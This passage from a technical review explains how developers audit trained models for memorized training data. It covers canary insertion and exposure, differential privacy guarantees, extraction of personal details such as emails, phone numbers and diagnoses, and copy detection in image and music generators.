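The method can guide the choice of training settings. The researchers trained two models to almost the same accuracy with different settings, and from one model they could extract a canary that occurred nine times in the training data. They also tested Smart Compose, Google's system for completing sentences in emails, by planting random word sequences between 1 and 10,000 times. Even with 10,000 copies, exposure reached only about 10 bits, which puts the canary in the top thousandth of possible phrases but is far too low for the researchers to extract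 it.

### A full audit

Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, describe a more recent procedure from Google Research. They audited Gemma 3 12B after fine-tuning it on about 466,000 Enron emails:

1. Ask the chat version of Gemma to write 6,000 emails that could have come from an American energy company around 2000. These are the canaries.
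2. Choose 3,000 of them at random and put them in the training data in place of ordinary emails. Keep the other 3,000 out as controls.
3. Fine-tune the model for one pass over the data.
4. Score the first 60 tokens of every canary by how much more probable fine-tuning made them: log Pr(canary | fine-tuned model) − log Pr(canary | original model). Check how well the scores separate planted canaries from controls.
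5. Prompt the model with the first 50 tokens of each canary and generate 10 more with greedy decoding. Count the completions within a chosen number of edits, from zero to five, and subtract the number of controls completed equally well.

The score in step 4 is a simpler version of the likelihood-ratio attack that uses the original model instead of dozens of reference models. Step 5 is a discoverable-extraction test with a short suffix.

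The researchers varied how strange the canaries were by changing the sampling temperature, a setting that makes improbable tokens more likely at higher values. At a temperature of 1 or below, Gemma wrote plausible business emails. At 2, the emails began sensibly but broke down into nonsense, and at 3 they were mostly a jumble of words from many languages. For comparison, the researchers also tried real held-out Enron emails, templates filled with invented personal details, and strings of random tokens.

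Canaries generated at high temperatures were the easiest to recognize as training data, but those generated at temperatures between 0.8 and 1.5 were easiest to complete, because greedy decoding tends to recover text to which the model assigns a fairly high probability. Random tokens were the strangest text, but they were weak canaries unless the researchers planted 30 copies of each.

The fine-tuning method helps explain this. The researchers used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. With the smallest set of added weights, the 1-billion-weight Gemma 3 memorized the most natural canaries best, and with larger sets it memorized stranger ones better. When the researchers trained all the weights, the model memorized even random tokens after 10 copies. The kind of canary that leaks most depends on the training method, so a developer should plant several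 kinds.

### Leakage through synthetic data

Some organizations fine-tune a model on private records, generate synthetic records with it, and release only the synthetic ones. Mitchell and colleagues tested whether this hides the originals. They sampled 100,000 emails from the fine-tuned Gemma, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them for five passes, and ran the audit on that copy. The copy had not trained directly on the canaries, so any difference between planted canaries and controls must have come through the synthetic emails or from chance.

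The table gives the share of planted canaries that the audit identified at a 1% false-positive rate:

| Canary type | 3 copies | 10 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written, temperature 0.8 | 2.8% | 17.2% |
| Model-written, temperature 2 | 2.4% | 32.7% |
| Real Enron emails | Not tested | 12.3% |
| Random tokens | Not tested | 2.4% |

Guessing would identify 1%, so the trace was weak at three copies and strong at ten. An older method, which only counts pairs of neighboring tokens in the synthetic emails, identified 1.5% of the temperature-2 canaries at 10 copies. Much of the leakage is evidently too diffuse for simple comparisons of wording to detect. The copy could also complete some of the planted canaries.

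The synthetic emails still revealed much less than the fine-tuned model did. An organization that keeps the model private and releases only its output reduces the risk, but it should audit the output before calling it anonymous.

### How the setup changes the reading

Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) show in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, an OpenAI study, that the same canary can look safe or fully memorized depending on how the tester plants it. They fine-tuned the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B to classify bank customers' questions. Each canary contained a customer name and a four-digit code that the model had to include in its answer. There were 10,000 possible codes, so the maximum exposure was 13.3 bits.

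When the code also appeared in the customer's question, the model learned to copy it. Median exposure was still below 1.2 after 64 copies of each canary when the researchers hid the code at test time. When they hid the code in the training questions, so that the model could learn it only by memorizing it, median exposure reached the maximum by 16 copies.

A test that leaves the code in the prompt would make the copying model look as if it had memorized everything. The researchers checked for this by replacing the code in the prompt with a different one, and the model always answered with the new code. They recommend testing each canary with its code visible, hidden and replaced. The canaries should also match the real data. If a company's training answers contain account details that are missing from the questions, canaries with codes visible in the questions will understate the risk.

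Timing mattered too. The next table shows the median exposure of canaries with eight copies each, under two schedules for the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights:

| Learning rate | Planted in first fifth of training | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.7 | 8.7 | 13.3 |
| Falling | 8.8 | 8.2 | 1.3 |

Memorization was strongest for recent canaries when the learning rate was constant, but with a falling rate, the last canaries arrived when training was barely changing the weights. A developer who plants every canary at one point in training could therefore measure close to the highest or lowest level of memorization, depending on the point chosen. Spreading the canaries through training in the same way as the real records avoids this.

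Canaries also affect each other's exposure. The median exposure of canaries with four copies was 3.4 when every canary had four copies, but it reached the maximum when the data also contained canaries with many more copies. The researchers did not establish why. Carlini and colleagues had suggested planting canaries at different frequencies in one run to see how many copies a model needs to memorize one. These results suggest that this design can make rare records look more exposed than they are.

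### What differential privacy promises

A canary audit measures the leakage that particular attacks can find. Differential privacy limits what any attack could find, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. The definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. Training involves randomness, so each dataset could produce many different models. For every set of possible models E, the training method must satisfy:

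Pr(training on D gives a model in E) ≤ e^ε × Pr(training on D′ gives a model in E) + δ

If ε and δ are both zero, the record has no effect on the result. At ε = 2, the probability of any outcome with the record is at most about 7.4 times its probability without the record, plus δ, which developers set to a tiny number. An attacker with a 1% false-positive rate could then identify at most about 7.4% of the records used in training. The same limit applies to anything computed from the model, including synthetic data.

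To get this guarantee, the developer limits how much each record can change the weights in a training step and adds random noise to the combined change. Google trained *VaultGemma* this way, with ε = 2 and δ of about one in 9 billion. Because noise makes training less stable, Google used very large batches, averaging about 518,000 sequences per step. The model correctly answered 11% of the questions in TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 40% for the similarly sized Gemma 3 1B. Google says the model is about as useful overall as ordinary models from five years earlier. Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* describes an open library for running and auditing this kind of training.

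An audit can check a claimed value of ε. Suppose a developer plants each canary once and identifies 30% of them at a 1% false-positive rate. Then e^ε must be at least about 30, so ε is at least 3.4, apart from sampling error and δ. If the developer had claimed ε = 2, the training code or the privacy calculation would have to be wrong. An estimate below 2 wouldn't confirm the claim, because a stronger attack might have identified more canaries.

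### Why repeated content is less protected

The guarantee covers one record, but the same content can appear in several. If a phone number occurs in seven records, removing one leaves six others for the model to learn from. For k copies, the general guarantee weakens from ε to kε. With seven copies and ε = 2, kε is 14. Since e¹⁴ is about 1.2 million, the limit rules out almost nothing.

*VaultGemma* counts each 1,024-token sequence as a separate record, so repeated text has weaker protection, although most of its sources contributed each document fewer than three times. A long document that appeared only once could also lose protection, because it could span several sequences. Deduplication removes repeated documents, but not separate documents that mention the same person. A developer with customer data can instead define a record as everything one customer contributed, which usually requires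 more noise for the same ε.

### Which secrets the guarantee covers

Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) show in *Memorization Is Not Extraction* that what a given ε means for extraction depends on how easily someone could guess the secret without the model. They measure this in bits of min-entropy, H, where the most likely value of the secret has a probability of 2⁻ᴴ. For a random four-digit PIN, H is log₂(10,000), or about 13.3 bits.

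An attacker who makes m guesses without the model succeeds with a probability of at most m × 2⁻ᴴ. Differential privacy with δ = 0 lets the model multiply this by at most e^ε. To keep the result below a chosen risk τ of up to one half, it is enough that:

H ≥ ε × log₂(e) + log₂(m/τ)

With ε = 2, 100 guesses and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 2.9 + 13.3, so the secret needs about 16.2 bits. A nonzero δ adds about δ to the attacker's chance of success. The following examples assume that every value is equally likely:

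| Secret | Bits | Chance in 100 guesses without the model | Upper limit with the model at ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-digit PIN | 13.3 | 1% | 7.4% |
| Date of birth within a century | 15.2 | 0.27% | 2.0% |
| Six-digit code | 19.9 | 0.01% | 0.07% |
| Nine-digit number | 29.9 | 0.00001% | 0.00007% |

The PIN and the date of birth fall short of 16.2 bits, so differential privacy at this setting doesn't guarantee a risk below 1%, although the model may not leak them. Real secrets are often easier to guess than these examples because people choose memorable PINs, and the calculation must count everything the attacker already knows. A secret that occurs k times needs more bits because kε replaces ε. For example, a nine-digit number that occurs seven times would need 33.5 bits but has only 29.9.

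Actual leakage can be far below these limits. Che and colleagues fine-tuned a Pythia model with 410 million weights on canaries with up to eight copies. With differential privacy at values of ε from 0.05 to 16, they found no measurable memorization, even though the theoretical limit was too loose to be informative for much of that range. Without differential privacy, memorization on a scale from 0 to 1 rose from 0.007 for one copy to 0.552 for eight.

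Canaries need secrets that are hard to guess, because recovering an easily guessed one is weak evidence of leakage. In another test on the 410-million-weight Pythia with ε = 4, the researchers set a threshold of 9.1 bits. Guessing without the trained model reproduced 32.1% of the canaries below the threshold and none of the 39 above it.

### Auditing without planting anything

Audits once required developers to train many models, some with the chosen records and some without. A developer can avoid this by including many records at random in a single run, as in the Gemma audit. The method by Cebere and colleagues that corrects for differences between members and non-members needs no extra run and gives a lower bound on ε. An auditor can use propensity scores to adjust individual guesses, or to treat the difference between the two groups as a separate leak and remove it from the total.

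A developer who held out a random share of the training data has no such difference to correct and can run the audit on real records. Random holdouts are therefore useful even to a developer who plants canaries.

### How well canaries stand in for real records

Random codes resemble account numbers, but a model may memorize a fact about someone's health differently. For this reason, Schwarzschild and colleagues claim only that their comparisons and trends hold, and do not translate exposure into a risk for real records. In the synthetic-data audit, real Enron emails leaked less than the strongest canaries and more than random tokens. Gemma may have trained on some Enron emails before the experiment, in which case fine-tuning would have added less. Either way, a developer can't assume that a strange-looking canary gives a worst case. A developer can better estimate leakage of typical data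 with held-out real records, and can use the strongest canaries to detect risks to unusual records.

Canaries can also make the model worse. The 3,000 canaries, with 10 copies each, replaced 6.4% of the Enron training emails. Large numbers of high-temperature canaries raised the model's error on ordinary emails, and synthetic emails from models trained on canaries resembled the real ones less closely. Mitchell and colleagues used so many to get clear statistics and suggest fewer for a production model. The far smaller insertions by Wei and colleagues did no noticeable harm, but fewer canaries and controls make an audit less precise. A developer could plant canaries in a second, otherwise identical model, but would have to pay for another training run and would be auditing a model that users never receive.

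*Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026) also raises the concern that someone preparing the data could spot the canaries and remove them. This is mainly a problem for outside auditors. In a developer's own audit, a deduplication step or quality filter could remove canaries by accident, so the developer should count how many canary copies remain in the final training data.

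Low measured leakage can also result from weak canaries. Mitchell and colleagues trained the 1-billion-weight Gemma with so little noise that its formal privacy guarantee was practically meaningless. Canaries generated by Gemma revealed leakage above the researchers' threshold for concern (75% of canaries identified at a 25% false-positive rate), but none of the older canary types did. The researchers call low measured leakage "necessary but often insufficient" for considering a model private, and recommend formal methods such as differential privacy for sensitive data.

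Che and colleagues found that a model can pass audits based on its loss even when someone can extract a secret from it. Exposure and the likelihood-ratio score are both calculated from the loss, so a developer with low values for both still needs to run extraction tests with more than one kind of prompt.

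## How is the leakage of personal details tested?

A model can output someone's phone number without reproducing the sentence around it, and the harm is the same. The standard 50-token test would miss this because it counts a passage only when all or nearly all of the suffix matches. It would also rarely sample a phone number. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) estimates that the Pile contains roughly 300,000 North American phone numbers among its 383 billion tokens, so only about one random 50-token suffix in 25,000 would include one.

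A test for personal details starts from a list of the details and checks whether the model produces each one exactly. Unlike canary secrets, which are chosen to be hard to guess, real details often follow patterns, so the tester also has to find out whether the model memorized a detail or inferred it from a pattern.

### Three ways to ask

Suppose that a gardening club's web page is in the training data and ends with "To join the waiting list, call Petra Oduya on 555-0142." A tester can try to recover the number in three ways:

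| Test | Prompt | What the questioner already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | "To join the waiting list, call Petra Oduya on" | The original text up to the number |
| Request by name | "The phone number of Petra Oduya is" | Her name |
| Open request | "Here are some phone numbers:" | Nothing about any person |

The completion test is discoverable extraction with the phone number as the suffix. The tester prompts the model with the training text that comes before the number and checks whether the model produces the number. Few users have that text, but someone with a redacted copy of the document might. Asking for a named person's phone number is closer to what an ordinary user might type. For an open request, the tester generates thousands of outputs and searches them for any personal detail that appears in the training data.

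### When the prompt gives the answer away

In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran all three tests in 32 languages on three mGPT models with 560 million to 13 billion weights. The models' training data is public, so the researchers could check who was in it. They also measured how much of each answer was already in the prompt. Their overlap score is the length of the longest run of characters that the prompt and the answer share, divided by the length of the answer.

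An email address's overlap with the prompt is the average of separate scores for the parts before and after the @ sign, weighted by length and ignoring endings such as ".com". For example, if the prompt is "name: Petra Oduya, email:" and the address is petra.oduya@gmail.com, all ten letters of the name are in the prompt, and so are four of the five letters of "gmail", because "email" contains "mail". The overlap is (10 × 1 + 5 × 0.8) / 15, or about 0.93.

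The largest model produced these numbers of correct details:

| Test | Email addresses | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | 527 (1.08%) | 118 (0.23%) |
| Request by name | 172 (0.06%) | 12 (under 0.01%) |
| Open request | 140 | 2,074 |

In the completion test, the average overlap was 0.90 for the email addresses the model got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong. When the researchers counted only prompts with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate fell almost to zero. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by only a digit or two. Of the 172 addresses the model gave when asked for a person's address by name, 143 were Gmail addresses, most of them built from that person's name.

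The researchers then repeated the tests with 16,826 records whose email addresses were not in the training data. At the same level of overlap, the model got these addresses right about as often as the ones it had trained on. This is strong evidence that most of its correct addresses were guesses.

The evidence is weaker for open requests. Luo and colleagues call leakage in this test negligible, but the model produced 2,074 real phone numbers from prompts that gave at most a country code. Some may be chance matches, but the researchers did not estimate how many. A few correct completions had little overlap with the prompt, including an English phone number with an overlap score of 0.20. A developer should investigate hits like these first, because they are the hardest to attribute to cues in the prompt.

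### Why other estimates are higher

Subramani and colleagues tested Pythia 6.9B on 483 personal details that they had checked by hand. Given up to 80 tokens of the original text, the model completed 13.6% of the details overall and nearly 20% of the email addresses. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) gave 200 tokens of context to GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights. The model completed 15% of 4,695 email addresses and 17% of 3,000 phone numbers.

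Neither study measured overlap, so some of these hits are probably guesses. The models and data also differ from those in the mGPT study. When Luo and colleagues tested GPT-J on the Enron emails, it completed only 0.95% of the addresses.

But guessing probably doesn't explain the whole difference. When Nazare and colleagues reworded the English prompts, the number of correct email addresses fell to between a quarter and a third of the original figure. The reworded prompts still described the same people, so a model that was only guessing addresses from names should have lost fewer. Part of the fall may have occurred because the reworded prompts were less likely to produce any address.

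The researchers also translated the prompts. Qwen2.5 7B, a multilingual model, produced 69% as many correct email addresses from Spanish prompts as from English ones. GPT-J, which was trained mainly on English, produced 15% as many, and its correct phone numbers fell from 495 to 21. Phone numbers probably fell more steeply because names stay the same in translation and help a model guess an email address, but not a phone number. Developers of multilingual models should still run the tests in every supported language, since users can obtain real details with translated prompts.

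The wording of an open request also affects how many personal details a model reveals. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, prompted GPT-J with a blank email header, in which fields such as "From:" and "To:" were empty. On average, each run of 5,000 prompts produced 374 different email addresses that were in the Enron data. Prompts taken from the openings of real training emails produced 413, and sentences that asked the reader to send an email somewhere produced 114. A tester who only asks for a list of addresses may therefore miss many that the model would write when completing a familiar kind of document. The prompts should include blank versions of documents that hold personal details, such as email headers, invoices and patient forms.

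Testers can recover personal details that occur only once in the training data, but much less often than details repeated many times. Across all the runs by Makhlouf and colleagues, seven models together produced 3 of the 1,806 email addresses that occurred once and 1,191 of the 4,422 that occurred at least 50 times.

### Scanning outputs automatically

Developers often use software to search a model's outputs for personal details. For the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, the Gemma Team used Google's Sensitive Data Protection service to scan the outputs that the team's 50-token test had classed as memorized. The service looks for text that fits broad patterns and rates the severity of each match as low, medium or high. The team counted matches of any severity and found none.

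The service ignores context, so it flags many strings that are not personal. In an example from Subramani and colleagues' own detector, 2147483647, a number common in computer code, looks like a phone number with a Dallas area code. Only about 22% of the strings their detector flagged as ordinary phone numbers were real ones, even though it was more accurate than the tool they compared it with. Because the service flags too much, the scan probably missed few details of the kinds it looks for, which makes a result of zero more reassuring.

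But the scan covered only outputs that closely matched a sampled training passage. If Gemma 3 had given a correct phone number in a sentence of its own, the output would not have counted as memorized and the team would not have scanned it. The sample was also uniform, so it probably contained few phone numbers. The team doesn't say how many memorized outputs it scanned. If it scanned 300 and found nothing, up to 1% of such outputs could still contain personal details. An earlier scan, reported by Mesnard, Hardin and colleagues (2024) in *Gemma*, found possible personal data in the first Gemma models' memorized outputs, though none at the highest severity.

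Detectors can also miss details, especially in specialized text. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) read 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the hospital records used to fine-tune the model. They found 30 identifiers that their detector had missed, 23 of which were only the patient's gender. They also found 98 sensitive details that the standard list of health identifiers doesn't cover, such as a history of substance use or a relative's role in the patient's care. A developer should have people read a sample of the outputs in which the software finds no personal details.

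### Checking a hit

The model may have invented a string that looks like a personal detail, so the tester should first search for it in the training data. In one test by Makhlouf and colleagues, GPT-Neo 1.3B wrote an average of 1,632 different strings that looked like email addresses, but only 27 were in the Enron data. The number of real addresses may be higher, because the researchers did not search the rest of the Pile.

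The tester should then check whom the detail belongs to. A company's general email address, such as one beginning with info@, is usually harmless. If the model gives someone else's real phone number as a person's own, it hasn't leaked that person's number, but the number's owner can still get unwanted calls.

A real detail may also be a lucky guess. Suppose a company uses 2,000 of the 10,000 phone numbers that share its first six digits. A model that has learned only those six digits and guesses the rest will produce a real number one time in five. Testers measure how often this happens by using matched controls, who are similar people not in the training data. They run the same prompts for both groups and subtract the controls' success rate from the rate for people in the training data.

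A fine-tuned model can also be compared with the original model. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on private German hospital records. They prompted it with the text leading up to a name, plus the name's first letter, and counted any name it produced that occurred anywhere in the records. The fine-tuned model produced 4,453 different names, but that count alone would overstate the leak, because the original model, which had never trained on the records, produced 3,974.

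Makhlouf and colleagues count every real address the model outputs as a leak, even if the model guessed it, because the person's contact details are exposed either way. Luo and colleagues want to count only addresses the model memorized. A developer needs both counts because memorization and guessing have different remedies. Removing Petra Oduya's record from the training data could stop the model from memorizing her address, but not from guessing that it is her name followed by @gmail.com.

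### Fine-tuning on private records

The risk is greatest when a developer trains on customer, medical or workplace records, because these contain many details that were never public and developers usually repeat them several times during training. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to diagnose patients, using 10,000 records from a Yale hospital system. The model reproduced 3,192 identifiers, including 901 names and 2,212 dates or ages, which the researchers checked against the patients' notes. They did not run the test on patients outside the training data, so some of the ages and dates may be guesses.

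Stopping training early may not solve the problem. In a related model, Li and colleagues found that copying had already risen substantially by the third or fourth pass over the data, while the model's diagnoses kept improving until the seventh.

The number of times a name occurs can also be a poor guide to the risk. In the German records, it explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced the name. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorized them only when Szep and colleagues made each training step about ten times larger. The model was trained to write follow-up plans, and the names appeared only in the records it read, not in the plans. A developer should therefore test for personal details from both the text a model reads and the answers it learns to write.

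Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, tested what different people could learn about a patient. They trained the 9-billion-weight Qwen3.5 for three passes on 378,035 notes from family doctors, then asked it to write a note about each patient. Some prompts held only facts that an acquaintance might know, some held the details in an appointment reminder, and the fullest also included parts of the patient's latest note. Another model judged whether each note revealed a sensitive diagnosis. The table gives the AUC for two diagnoses with the prompts that included no part of the note (0.5 is no better than chance):

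| What the questioner knows | Abortion | HIV |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, occupation and family | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| The same facts and the patient's name | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| The same facts, name and some medications | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit, doctor and practice | 0.91 | 0.82 |

To separate memory from inference, the researchers used the same kinds of prompt for patients who were not in the training data but were similar in age, sex and number of notes. When the prompts included the appointment details, the AUC for these patients was only about 0.62 for abortion and 0.50 for HIV. When the prompts included less information, being in the training data made almost no difference on average across the six diagnoses tested.

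These figures cover only notes that mentioned the diagnosis, about a third of the notes for abortion and HIV. The researchers also trained only on notes from patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis and left names in the notes, so the results are closer to a worst case than to a typical hospital model.

Given the appointment details, the model generated notes of which 95.9% copied at least 30 consecutive tokens from the patient's own records. That figure overstates the harm, because 36% of the copied tokens were standard wording, such as lists of symptoms the patient did not have. The copied passages came from an average of 2.81 notes per patient, so details of one visit could lead the model to reveal information from others. A developer who tested this model using only patients' names and general facts about them would have found almost no leakage of diagnoses, even though anyone with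 an appointment reminder could obtain those diagnoses.

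## How are image, music and video models tested?

Two copies of a photograph can look identical and still differ in most of their pixels, because compressing, cropping or brightening an image changes the numbers that encode it. Testers therefore have to choose a measure of similarity and a threshold above which two images count as the same, rather than look for exact matches as they can with tokens. Both choices affect how much copying the test finds.

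The usual test of an image model works as follows:

1. Choose captions from the training data, usually those of images that occur many times.
2. Generate many images from each caption. Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps, so each run normally gives a different picture.
3. Use an embedding model to turn every generated image and every training image into a list of numbers.
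4. Find the training image closest to each generated one and record the similarity.
5. Look at the pairs above the threshold and decide by eye which are copies.

CLIP, a common embedding model, gives high similarity scores to images of similar subjects, so it may match two different photographs of a red car. SSCD, a model built for copy detection, is better at finding copies. Its scores are close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) used SSCD on 100,000 images that Stable Diffusion 2.1 made from real users' prompts, and about 1.2% scored above 0.5 against at least one training image. A score above 0.5 indicates only a possible copy, and the search probably missed some copies because it covered only about 40% of the training images.

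### The 2023 extraction study

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) established this kind of test. The researchers took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 images from each, or 175 million in all. If at least 10 of the 500 images from a caption were nearly identical to each other, they treated the picture as probably memorized and compared it with the training image.

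They measured the distance between two images a and b, each with n pixel values between 0 and 1, as:

d(a, b) = √( Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² / n )

The researchers counted a generated image as a copy if it was within a distance of 0.15 of a training image, and found 94 copies. For comparison, saving an image as a medium-quality JPEG puts it about 0.02 from the original. Checking the 1,000 strongest candidates by eye raised the total to 109. More than half of the copies showed a recognizable person.

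They also tested Imagen, a larger Google model, and extracted 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images. They concluded that Imagen memorized far more than Stable Diffusion, but the two rates are hard to compare because the Stable Diffusion test went much further down the list of duplicates. A test on unusual images is better evidence. Imagen reproduced 3 of the 500 most unusual images, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000. Each of those three images occurred only once in Imagen's training data, so removing duplicates would not have protected them.

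A fixed distance failed on CIFAR-10, a public set of tiny photographs. Even with a threshold of 0.05, nearly all the images flagged as copies were blue skies or green fields. The researchers instead counted a generated image as a copy if it was much closer to one training image than to the next 50. One generated sky was 0.06 from its nearest training image, but many other training images were about as close. A real copy was 0.07 from its source and more than 0.2 from almost every other training image. With this rule, they found copies of 1,280 different training images among about a million samples from 16 models.

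### The swap test

None of these thresholds comes with a false-positive rate. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, provide one by comparing the training images with held-out images:

1. Take equal numbers of training and held-out images, ideally by splitting one collection at random before training.
2. Generate samples and score how much more they resemble the training images. One possible score is the number of samples that nearly duplicate a training image, minus the number that nearly duplicate a held-out one.
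3. Pool the real images, label a random half of them "training", and calculate the score again. Repeat this B times.
4. Calculate p = (1 + number of relabelings that score at least as high as the true labels) / (1 + B).

If the model memorized nothing, the labels that correctly mark which images were in the training set should score no higher than random labels. With 199 random relabelings, the smallest possible p-value is 0.005.

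Majhi and Bagchi trained small diffusion models on different amounts of CIFAR-10 and drew 500 samples from each. A sample counted as a copy if its distance from a training image was less than a quarter of the typical distance between neighboring real images. The p-values come from a score that combines all cut-offs up to that distance:

| Training images | Copies in 500 samples | Different images copied | p |
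|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 483 | 96 | 0.005 |
| 200 | 401 | 128 | 0.005 |
| 500 | 103 | 74 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 0.13 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 50,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.66 |

Copying depended on training time as well as the amount of data. When the researchers trained on 1,000 images for three times as long, the number of copies rose from 2 to 24.

The zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers compared each model's samples with at most 2,000 of its training images. Five hundred samples are also too few to reveal rare copying. Nasr and colleagues extracted 1,280 images from CIFAR-10 models, or about one new image per 820 samples. When Majhi and Bagchi planted copies among the samples of a model that made none, the near-duplicate count always detected 10 copies in 500 samples but sometimes missed 5 in 500.

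The swap test's main advantage is that it avoids false alarms. An older data-copying test checks whether generated images lie closer to the training images than held-out images do. It flagged 10 of 24 generators that reproduced essentially nothing, because a model can produce images close to the training images without having been trained on them. For example, a model that draws only average-looking faces will be fairly close to most real faces. In a simulation with a model that had no access to the training set, the older test gave strong evidence of copying, while the swap test gave p = 0.91.

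The result also depends on which score is used. When Majhi and Bagchi used the swap test to measure how often a sample's nearest real image was a training image, it flagged 7 of the 24 generators that did not copy. Those 7 had probably overfitted, so their outputs tended to be closer to the training images without copying any. Counting near-duplicates flagged none of the 24, and both scores flagged all four generators that did copy.

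### Which images has the model memorized?

A developer also needs to know which images a model reproduces. There is nothing to relabel when testing a single image, so Majhi and Bagchi use matched controls and a conformal test. They audited Stable Diffusion v1.4 with MemBench, a benchmark of prompts that trigger known memorized images, using the 61 images they could still download. For each one, they generated images from its trigger prompts and took the median SSCD similarity to the original. As controls, they generated 12 images from each of 300 captions of training images that the model had not memorized, and compared them with the caption's original image.

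They then limited the false-discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported images that are not memorized, to 5%. The method ranks the 61 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/61, and reports the first k images. Here k was 36, which gives a p-value limit of 0.0295, so no more than 7 of the 300 controls could score as high as a reported image. When the researchers set some controls aside and tested them as candidates, the audit reported at least one of them in only 0.01% of random splits.

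Two plausible ways of choosing the comparison gave badly wrong results:

- **Comparing with random images.** The researchers checked whether a caption's outputs resembled its own original more than they resembled random images. This flagged 596 of 2,365 controls. A caption describes its image, so a model that draws a red barn on request will produce something closer to the original barn than to a random photograph.
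- **Mixing captions.** They built control medians by drawing single outputs from many different captions. This removed most of the natural variation between captions and made the controls' spread about three times too narrow (0.016 instead of 0.050). The audit then reported 47 images instead of 36.

MemBench's own rule flags an image if any output scores above 0.5. It flagged 39 images, but only 30 were among the 36 that the audit reported. Much of the disagreement arises because the rule uses the highest score, while the audit uses the median, which misses images the model copies only occasionally. When Majhi and Bagchi applied the audit to the highest score, with 12 outputs for every image and control, it reported about 46 images. A developer should usually prefer this version because even one copy in 12 outputs is a leak.

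### Mitigations under an error rate

Majhi and Bagchi repeated the audit with several methods that are meant to prevent copying while the model generates an image. They generated new controls under each method:

| Method | Reported by the median audit | Any output above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 39 |
| Random tokens added to the prompt | 11 | 22 |
| Random numbers added to the prompt | 10 | 22 |
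| Model's attention to the prompt rescaled | 6 | 17 |
| Prompt's embedding adjusted | 0 | 21 |
| Prompt's embedding adjusted more strongly | 0 | 9 |

Most of the methods roughly halve memorization under the benchmark's rule, but remove between two-thirds and all of it according to the audit. The median score can fall to the controls' level while some outputs are still copies, so the audit's larger reductions don't show that the methods work better than people thought. After the milder embedding adjustment, the audit detected no memorization, but 21 images still had at least one output scoring above 0.5. The researchers acknowledge that testing for such occasional copies requires using the highest score rather than the median.

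A mitigation can also look more effective than it is when its results are averaged over images that include weakly memorized ones. For this reason, *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) keeps only images with an SSCD score above 0.7. *Broken Memories* (2026) reports that its method cuts memorized outputs to 0.0%. Before relying on such a figure, a developer should check which images it covers, how many outputs each prompt produced and what counted as a copy.

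An audit can also miss memorization if it compares each output only with the training image whose caption was used as the prompt. When Majhi and Bagchi tested Stable Diffusion 2 on a list of 197 prompts, they found no images that the model typically reproduced from their own captions. Yet 1,184 of the 1,576 outputs closely matched another image on the list. Many of the originals were product photographs of the same room with different floors, and the model had memorized the room. Testers should therefore search all the training images, including those with other captions. Newer models may reproduce only parts of what they memorized. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 no longer fully reproduced one template shared by training images but still drew recognizable parts, such as a person in the same pose.

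### Music

A generated song can copy a recording, a melody, lyrics or a singer's voice, and each needs its own test. *Generation or Replication* (Bralios, Wichern and colleagues, 2023) looks for copied recordings by comparing spectrograms, which show how a sound's energy is spread across frequencies over time. This was more reliable than comparing learned embeddings. But it can miss a copied melody, because the same tune played on another instrument has a different spectrogram.

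If the music exists as written notes, testers can compare melodies almost like text. *PhraseVAE and PhraseLDM* (2025) turns each melody into a string and counts the edits between two strings. It uses the two closest training melodies to decide whether a song is memorized, much as the CIFAR-10 test compares a near match with its neighbors. *SSIMuse* (2025) also detects copies that are faster or slower than the original. For audio, testers can use models that recognize different versions of the same song.

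*Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these detectors on MixAudio, which generates separate instrument parts from audio examples. Four detectors searched the training data for the closest match to each of 994 generated parts. Three listeners then judged the 171 parts that at least one detector had flagged, and confirmed 32 matches.

| Detector | What it compares | Confirmed matches found |
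|---|---|---|
| musicDNA | Versions of a composition | 29 of 32 |
| CLEWS | Versions of a composition | 22 of 32 |
| CLAP | General sound | 1 of 32 |
| MusicLM-style test | Overall mix of audio tokens | 1 of 32 |
| MusicGen-style test | Audio tokens at the same positions | 0 of 32 |

Even musicDNA flagged 30 parts that the listeners rejected, so a person still has to listen to the matches. Most of the researchers work for the company that makes both MixAudio and musicDNA, and the listeners were among the paper's authors. Of the 32 matches, 31 involved a second copy of the recording that the user had supplied as an example. The model could have copied the example instead of reproducing memorized training data, so these cases test how well the detectors find matches but provide little evidence about memorization.

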